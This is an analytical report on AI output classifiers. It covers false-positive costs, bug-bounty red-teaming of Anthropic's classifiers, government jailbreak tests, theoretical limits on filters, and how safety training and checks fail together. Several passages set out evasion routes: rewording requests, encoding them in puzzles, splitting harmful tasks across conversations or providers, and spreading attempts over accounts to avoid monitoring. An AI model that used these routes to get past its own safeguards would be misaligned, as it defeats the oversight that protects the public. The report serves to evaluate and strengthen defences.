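| Total fallbacks | 100 | 15 | 15 |

In the last column, the new classifier misses four of the ten harmful requests that the old one caught, yet the total still falls by 85%. Anthropic didn't publish the change in false negatives, which is needed to distinguish these cases. A classifier that "generally" triggers on dangerous research could catch 99% of it or 90%.

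Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can reduce both kinds of error, so the August update did not necessarily let more harm through. But a smaller safety margin leaves less room for mistakes near the boundary, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Outsiders can confirm that more harmless questions get answers, but testing how the update affected dangerous ones is much harder.

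### What the September figures count

Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Such requests, which the old safeguards stopped, would now pass even if the classifier were no more accurate.

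Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) instead describes the change as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. That figure includes correct interventions and doesn't cover all users, so the two descriptions would agree only if nearly all the interventions had been mistakes. Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which appears to be the August reduction rather than a further one.

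### Tests of harmless requests that sound alarming

People can easily tell that the giraffe and blood test examples are harmless, though Fable's first classifier had trouble with them. Researchers have also built tests from harmless requests that sound dangerous. The best known, XSTest (2023), includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. It was designed to find models that refuse because of a single word, and a later version adds responses so that developers can use it to test guard models.

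The 2026 guards HaloGuard 2.0 and StreamGuard still wrongly flag about 5% of XSTest's harmless responses. That is around a hundred times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on real traffic, but the two rates aren't a fair comparison of the classifiers. XSTest contains only difficult cases, and most real traffic contains nothing that sounds dangerous. The guards also cover many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's classifiers covered only weapons.

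XSTest has become less informative over time. Its questions are public, and developers may have trained their classifiers on similar ones. It also mainly tests how classifiers handle alarming words, whereas Fable's failures at launch were triggered by subject matter. A classifier could allow every harmless question about how to kill a Python process and still block every question about cell biology.

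Small tests of either kind can reveal a serious problem but can't confirm a very low error rate. The MMLU test found no blocks in 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. A classifier that wrongly blocked 5% of such questions would still block none of the 45 about 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless questions with no blocks. Only the companies that run these services have easy access to that much realistic traffic.

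### Who is blocked most often

At Fable's launch, how often users were wrongly blocked depended heavily on their occupation. A biology teacher would have been wrongly blocked constantly, and an economist might never have been. The August update helped the teacher more than the research biologist. Anthropic says healthcare professionals can get more support with clinical tasks, but Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

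Error rates can also vary by language. The multilingual version of HaloGuard scores much lower in Hindi than in English, as an earlier section reported, partly because it misses many harmful responses. Hindi speakers therefore get less protection, whether or not they also have more harmless answers blocked. To know which problem to fix, a developer needs to measure how often the check misses harmful answers and how often it blocks harmless ones in each language.

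Setting a separate threshold for each language could even out the false positive rates. But if the classifier is weaker in one language, matching its false positive rate to the English one would let more harmful text through in that language, and an attacker could choose to write in it. Improving the training data for that language would avoid this trade-off, though it takes longer.

The same problem can occur within one language. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers trained on popular datasets of abusive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English as when they were not. The bias came partly from the human labels in the training data. Those classifiers were far simpler than the guard models of 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the gap. But a guard trained on another model's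 labels could pick up the same kind of bias, and a test that reports only an average wouldn't reveal it.

### How many false positives are worth accepting?

The case for accepting many false positives is that a missed answer could do far more damage than a wrong block. If q is the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful, M the average damage from letting a harmful one through and F the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile when

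q × M > (1 − q) × F

In the first example, q was 1.9%, so blocking is worthwhile if a missed harmful answer is more than about 53 times as bad as a wrong block. Missing an answer that could help someone build a biological weapon is easily that bad.

Most harmful answers wouldn't lead to an attack, because the person may lack the skill or the materials, or may only be curious. If one in 10,000 would, the check wrongly blocks about 526,000 harmless exchanges for each attack it prevents. If each wrong block wastes five minutes, that adds up to about 22 years of working time. This is a large loss, but small compared with an attack that kills thousands of people.

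Anthropic argues that Fable needed broad blocking because the model could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch, because a biologist who got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable was hardly worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing, and programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner.

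The argument is weaker when a wrong block does more harm than a five-minute delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes AI requests, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If such users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the stricter check can't prevent harm from what they do there.

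In medicine, wrongly blocking an answer could lead to deaths. Anthropic gives two examples of dual-use research to explain why harmful and harmless biology are hard to tell apart: live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom. Broad blocking could slow down this kind of research, and if a wrong block delays a useful drug, F is no longer small.

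Loosening the check only for vetted users can reduce the number of harmless answers it stops. Suppose only one exchange in 10 million from verified scientists is harmful. With the error rates from the first example, about one flag in 5,000 would be correct, so the check would mostly obstruct legitimate research. Anthropic has introduced a verification programme for life scientists, and in September it said it expected to open enrolment soon for access to Claude Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities. But vetting takes time, and a student or a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large drug company. An attacker who stole a vetted user's account would also get the looser checks.

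The August update makes the launch settings harder to defend as a lasting policy. If Anthropic could remove 85% of biology fallbacks within two months and still catch nearly all dangerous requests, most of the blocking had added little protection. If the new classifier misses noticeably more dangerous requests, the update restored users' answers but reduced safety. Anthropic could show which happened by publishing the false negative rates from before and after the update.

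## How well do output checks hold up under attack?

An attacker can rewrite a request hundreds of times and needs only one version to get through, so a check's false negative rate on ordinary traffic doesn't show how well it resists attack. To find out how hard a check is to defeat, developers pay people to attack their systems, and government institutes run their own tests.

### How a red-team test works

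Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, to recruit people to attack its first Constitutional Classifiers. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. All got the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of the system's design. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

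A vague answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so the test also needs to measure detail. Anthropic asked a helpful-only model, which rarely refuses, the ten questions and listed the key facts from its answers to each one. A language model then counted how many of those facts appeared in each answer the red-teamers obtained. If the helpful-only model's answers to a question typically contain 12 of the listed facts, an answer with six or more counts as a success.

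In this first test, a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions. Later tests used eight questions, and Anthropic counted any attack that succeeded on more than five of them as a serious failure.

Anthropic counts how many questions an attack gets answered because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attack gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Anthropic used a similar calculation to argue that its classifiers could cut the help available to a novice by several orders of magnitude. But the calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and it overstates the protection if the attacker can ask again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

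The grading is probably the weakest part of the design. Most of the highest-scoring reports in the first test came from rewording questions until they sounded harmless, or from getting very long answers that scored well because they covered so much. Anthropic thinks many of these answers were graded as much more useful than they were.

### The prototype and the public demonstration

About 183 people actively took part in the first test. Anthropic estimates from usage logs and surveys that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why it usually says "over 3,000 hours". None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail, though nine contained answers to more than six. At the unguarded model's full level of detail, no participant answered more than six questions across all their reports.

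The choice of questions affected the results a lot. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a tester who happened to pick ten easy questions might have concluded that the system was weak.

A bug caused the one report that looked like a universal jailbreak. It let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response, which would be most of a typical 160-token answer. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, 2% of attacks succeeded against an input classifier alone, and adding the output classifier reduced this to 0.5%.

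The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A check that blocked everything would have passed the test, so the result showed only that a very strict system could resist this group of attackers.

Anthropic tested a more usable version of the system in a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. No one got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, because it needed changes for some questions and had to supply parts of one answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

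The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a product it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers. But a hostile government could spend far more than a week on an attack and would have a stronger incentive than a prize.

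The grader made mistakes too. It refused to score about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results. Most people submitted again.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic later ran similar bounties on the four systems compared in earlier sections. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report from Anthropic's counts.

| System | Guarded model | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Approximate 95% interval |
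|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals treat failures as rare, independent events. If a test should produce μ failures on average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k:

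P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

For the last system, k is 1. If μ were 0.025, the chance of one or more failures would be 2.5%. If μ were 5.57, the chance of one failure or none would be e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) = 2.5%. Dividing both values of μ by 198 thousand attempts gives 0.0001 and 0.028 failures per thousand attempts.

The last system's failure rate is less than a third of the first one's, but their intervals overlap, which leaves open whether the rates differ. If both systems were equally strong, chance would split their 14 failures at least this far in the last one's favour about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for exchange classifiers as a group. The three later systems all use them, and together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce a gap this large from the first system's rate less than 5% of the time.

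Even these figures imply too much certainty, because the attempts weren't independent. One skilled person can develop an attack over thousands of attempts and then submit several versions of it. The success rate per attempt also falls if attackers send more useless attempts. Many participants in the last test were probably using software, since they averaged about 114 attempts an hour.

Anthropic also changed the test for the third and fourth systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted money towards attacks that worked on many questions, and gave participants practice questions with the grading lists. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the later systems may be stronger than their rates suggest. The models the classifiers protect changed too, though Anthropic believes the classifiers matter more than the model behind them.

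The time attackers needed follows a similar pattern. Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody found one for the last system in 1,736 hours.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system either, in 569,000 attempts. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore shows only that its participants didn't find one for the reward offered.

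### Tests of deployed systems

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside bounty on Fable 5's classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if attackers could find three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours on average, a test of that length would still find none 5% of the time (e⁻³). The result is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of work, which ten people could do in a week. If Fable 5's safeguards were only as strong as those in the February 2025 demonstration, where people found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a 1,000-hour test would find none 76% of the time.

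An external partner of Anthropic sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none of them. That is useful protection against people who copy attacks from the internet, but developers can train their checks on public techniques, so the test doesn't measure how Fable handles new ones.

UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable within a brief first round of testing, according to Anthropic. The institute had already found a universal jailbreak of the safeguards against malicious hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that this jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools.

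The search took about six hours, DigitalToday reports. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented a final check of whether the fix worked. Fable and GPT-5.5 have different safeguards and faced different tests, so these results can't be used to rank them. But experts took about six hours to do on one system what bounty participants hadn't done on another in 1,000 hours, so a count of testing hours means little without knowing who did the testing.

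Test results also depend on what the testers know. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) reports that the company gave early versions of its safeguards and data from its classifiers to UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Some of the testers' attacks misled the classifiers themselves, and one sophisticated universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Ordinary attackers don't have this access, so such tests overstate how easy a system is to break from outside, but they can find a flaw before a patient attacker does.

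UK AISI has been able to break every system it has tested, but doing so now takes more effort. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the institute found every system vulnerable, although universal jailbreaks took longer to find. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with most of the leading developers, also gives a success rate of 100% and says the attacks have become significantly harder.

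Independent testers don't always get access to a model before its release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, from UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still find problems after the release, when people are already using the model.

Red-team tests of a classifier can't reveal that the company has left it switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026.

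### How much does a successful attack unlock?

People can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Amazon researchers reported a more consequential bypass, which led the US government to restrict Fable in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

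Anthropic concluded that the attack had only unlocked requests in Fable's safety margin, which are probably harmless. The distinction is sensible because an attacker gains little from a model that does what free tools already do. But Anthropic was judging its own product when it wanted the restrictions lifted. CAISI also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

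To settle such arguments, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times as serious as the one below. If an attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

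The same jailbreak can therefore become less severe over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's severity level would be 0.

The scale also helps readers interpret company statements. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the top level, as it does in the draft scale, the statement does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks.

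### What theory rules out

These tests leave open whether a better check could stop every attack. Two theoretical papers argue that it couldn't, at least under certain assumptions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider checks that judge what a text means instead of looking for particular words. They assume that the guarded model can follow almost any instruction and write programs. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, holds that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. If "harmful" describes what a program does when it runs, no check can always classify programs correctly.

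This result doesn't establish how often a check will be wrong. A check could classify nearly all real programs correctly and block the few it can't analyze. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still useful.

Glukhov and colleagues similarly argue that if an attacker and a model share a reversible way of rewriting answers, they can make a forbidden answer look like a permitted one. A check that reads only the rewritten answer can't tell the two apart. An exchange classifier is harder to fool because it may also read the instructions for the rewriting.

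In Glukhov and colleagues' third argument, the attacker doesn't need to disguise anything. An attacker who knows how to divide a harmful task into harmless parts can ask for each part separately and put the answers together. The attacker can succeed even if the check judges every part correctly. In principle, a check could judge combinations of answers, but 1,000 answers contain about 8 trillion groups of five. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, where limits on access matter as well as filters.

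Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Their proofs rely on standard kinds of assumption from cryptography, such as that some puzzles can't be solved with less than a certain amount of computation. If someone puts a request inside a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't, the filter can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers prove that for some models, no efficient filter on requests can work, and they describe a setting in which filtering outputs is also computationally intractable.

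They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety, and that the model's own judgement has to be part of the solution. This applies directly to the small, cheap classifiers that companies prefer, which are by design weaker than the models they guard. But the proof shows only that such models can exist, and doesn't establish that attacks of this kind work well on Claude or ChatGPT today.

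The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Activation probes do have that access, so the result doesn't directly apply to them, though they may still be insecure.

A filter can also block anything it can't read. Anthropic trained its 2025 input classifier to stop requests to set up a coded exchange. This causes more false positives, because people have legitimate reasons to work with encrypted files and invented languages.

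### Raising the cost of an attack

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It says it aims to make the remaining ones require enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

Attacks that evade output checks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the response. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under the first attack and to 32.3% under the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about 15%. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would find it hard to rely on the answers from either attack. However, the difference between the two suggests that attackers can look for methods that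 reduce accuracy less, and more capable models may stay more accurate under such attacks.

A company may also notice people searching for an attack, because the classifiers block some of their attempts. In the comparison of four systems, Anthropic counted only attempts by people whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. The 198,000 attempts on the last system therefore included at least 9,900 blocked ones. Bounty participants had permission to fail this often, but an ordinary account that did so would give the company plenty of chances to notice. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, one of the programme's aims is to test whether the company's monitoring can detect attacks.

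Attackers can reduce the risk of being caught by spreading their attempts over many accounts, or by practising on an open guard model that nobody monitors. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without having to find one themselves, which is why the severity scale includes how easy a technique is to obtain.

The company then has to respond quickly. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and brought Fable back online within three weeks. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. If each fix widens the safety margin a little, a long series of attacks could make the check much more annoying for ordinary users, even if no attacker does serious harm.

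### What one exchange doesn't reveal

The argument about harmless parts applies to ordinary misuse of chatbots. A fraudster could ask for a polite letter from a bank in one conversation, a web form that collects card details in another, and a list of clubs for retired people in a third. Each request has an honest use, and a check that blocked all of them would be useless to banks, shops and charities. Only a comparison of the conversations would reveal the fraud.

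Monitoring can find such patterns afterwards, but only if the company can link the conversations to one person, which is hard if the person uses several accounts.

Some exchanges are ambiguous even when the check covers the full text. Anthropic's list of high-risk hacking work includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own network. The work looks the same as a real break-in, and the difference is who does it and with whose permission. A user can claim to have permission, but a classifier can't verify that from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

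Output checks are harder to do well when a model can use software tools to run commands, because the harm may come from the action rather than from anything the user reads. The same command to delete a folder is routine on the user's own computer but sabotage on someone else's. A command can also start a program whose contents the check hasn't examined. To judge these actions, a check needs information about the surrounding system, such as who owns the files and what the program does.

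Harm can also build up over a long task. Anthropic ran Fable 5 through 410 attempts to build exploits for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, but only after an average of 27 turns. The early turns probably looked like normal programming. A late flag may be good enough when the dangerous result comes at the end, as it usually does with an exploit, but it would be too late if the model deleted a company's backups on the third turn. The exploit tasks were undisguised, so the test doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

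An exchange classifier can read the whole task at every turn within one conversation. But an attacker can start a new conversation for each stage and carry the results across, or give some stages to another company's model. In that case, neither company would have a complete record of the task.

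## How do output checks compare with safety training?

Most of the attacks in the previous section had to get past both the model's safety training and the output check. Developers use safety training to stop a model from writing harmful drafts, and output checks to catch the ones it sometimes writes anyway.

### Three kinds of safety training

The simplest form of safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers, then fine-tune the model on the pairs. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model learns to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse, much as an input check does, so slightly rewording a request can change whether the model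 refuses it.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two prompts that ask OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answers in full when the prompt could pass for a physics exercise, but refuses when the wording is a little more suspicious.

OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written policies. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy, that has its own policy on what an answer may contain. OpenAI gives a model the prompt and the policy, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the final model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it has to remember the policy.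 The final model still has to choose between complying and refusing.

In August 2025, OpenAI described safe-completion training, which it had used for GPT-5. This adds a middle option, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details. When even that would be unsafe, the model refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

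r = h × s

The table shows how this works with invented scores for a borderline request.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General explanation with one questionable detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

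The model learns to be as helpful as it can without breaking the policy, because a harmful answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets very little. Multiplying the scores has a possible weakness, shown in the last row. Extra helpfulness can make up for a small violation unless the safety score drops steeply at the first questionable detail.

OpenAI also had to change its policy, which had been based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. For example, the model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information they ask for would otherwise be allowed.

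### How well safe-completion training worked

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed from each other only in safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other trained on safe completions. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The first comparison is therefore better evidence about the training method, while the second shows how the models available to users differed.

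The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. More than half were about illicit activity, and the rest covered erotic content, hate speech and private information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

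In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the added failures were less serious. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Since the controlled pair showed no overall gain on malicious prompts, much of GPT-5 Thinking's gain there probably came from something other than safe-completion training.

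In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so a model can gain a point just by adding that information.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Unsafe answers to these prompts also became less harmful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 3.7% could cause high harm and 11.0% moderate harm, a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3.

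OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer.

| | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answers judged more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

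In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. Reviewers still rated about one in ten of GPT-5's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the results are better evidence about borderline requests than about determined attackers. Even with this training, OpenAI used its biology check on GPT-5's output.

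### What a check adds to a trained model

Anthropic's automated test, described earlier, gives the clearest evidence of what a check adds to safety training. In it, request and response classifiers together cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed 5.1% (4.4/86) of the attacks that training had let through.

The opening section gave the size of the test as 10,000 prompts, but Anthropic's paper describes a held-out set of 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts were disguised in ways that did not appear in the classifiers' augmented training data, and Anthropic kept only those that worked on a model without safety training. An attempt counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in that model's answers, including at least two harmful ones.

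At these rates, training would have stopped about 795 of 5,681 attempts, the classifiers would have stopped another 4,636, and 250 would have succeeded. Anthropic didn't test the classifiers on a model without safety training, so we don't know how well they would work alone. The success rate would have been 18.4% if they had missed all 795 attempts that training stopped, and 5.1% if they had missed the same share of those as of the rest.

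There are other reasons not to rely on the classifiers alone. They covered only chemical weapons, so a model without safety training would still have helped with fraud or harassment. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers can change their approach after each failure. Anthropic chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many of the attacks in its jailbreak dataset as possible, so the classifiers may catch a smaller share of new attacks.

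The two classifiers cut attack success to 0.5% on a sample of red-teamers' prompts. On the same prompts, a model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer 16% of the time, and training alone reduced this only to 14%. The red-teamers had written these prompts to defeat a trained model behind classifiers. Training would have looked much better on plain harmful requests, which it handles well.

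In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested an older open model, Vicuna-7B, with and without a guard model. With only the model's own refusals, 7% of 100 plain harmful requests succeeded, and 74% succeeded after an automated search rewrote them. Adding a guard model with 8 billion parameters reduced the success rate to 0% for the plain requests and 3% for the rewritten ones. But under a second kind of attack, with a much smaller search budget, 19% of attempts got past the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the attack and on the other safeguards around it.

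*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) gives another reason to be cautious about guards. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the ten guards tested, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones. Two other guards could be made to write harmful content.

Comparisons of training and checks also depend on which classifier grades the results. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tests safety-trained models and guard models on the same attacks and grades the results with three classifiers. One is Llama Guard 3, and a version of Llama Guard is also among the defences tested. A classifier can't detect its own mistakes, so the other two classifiers give better evidence of what Llama Guard misses.

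### When both layers fail

An attack on a protected model succeeds only if training lets it through and the check misses it. If training lets through a share a of attacks and the check misses a share b, the joint failure rate is

a × b

but only if the failures are independent. For example, if a is 10% and b is 5%, 0.5% of attacks succeed.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates why layering safeguards is attractive. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time are much safer than one that fails 1% of the time, because all ten would fail together only once in 10 billion cases. But the actual failure rate will be far higher if the same thing can defeat all ten.

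Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate for two layers that judge the same input. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the joint rate is

ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The table applies this to one pair of fairly weak layers and one pair of strong ones.

| Correlation | a = 10%, b = 5% | a = 1%, b = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.50% | 0.01% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 1.15% | 0.11% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 2.46% | 0.31% |
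| As correlated as possible | 5.00% | 1.00% |

A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles how often the weak layers fail together, but it makes the strong layers fail together 11 times as often. So as the layers improve, it becomes more important to know whether they fail on the same attacks.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about physical safety systems. Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time for separate reasons, but one time in 1,000 a shared cause defeats both. The joint failure rate is

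0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.11%

and the shared cause accounts for about nine tenths of it. For a language model and its guard, the shared cause could be a language that neither handles well.

Failures can also be correlated just because some attacks are harder to stop. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy, with training letting through 2% of them and the check missing 1%. The other 10% are hard, with training letting through 82% and the check missing 41%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but the joint rate is

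0.9 × 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.41 = 3.4%

This is nearly seven times the 0.5% expected if the two layers failed independently across all attacks, even though they do fail independently within the easy attacks and within the hard ones.

### How correlated are the failures?

The closest evidence on the correlation between safety training and an output check is indirect and comes from other pairs of safeguards.

 

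*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that a check should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, almost exactly the share expected if their errors were independent.

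A guard model and a safety-trained model are both language models, so they may resemble Yang's two judges more than they resemble a judge and a list of rules. Yang couldn't tell how much of the overlap arose because some actions are harder to judge, and estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. The study also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks, and such attackers would look for cases that both miss.

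The study also shows that a layer's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Adding more rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

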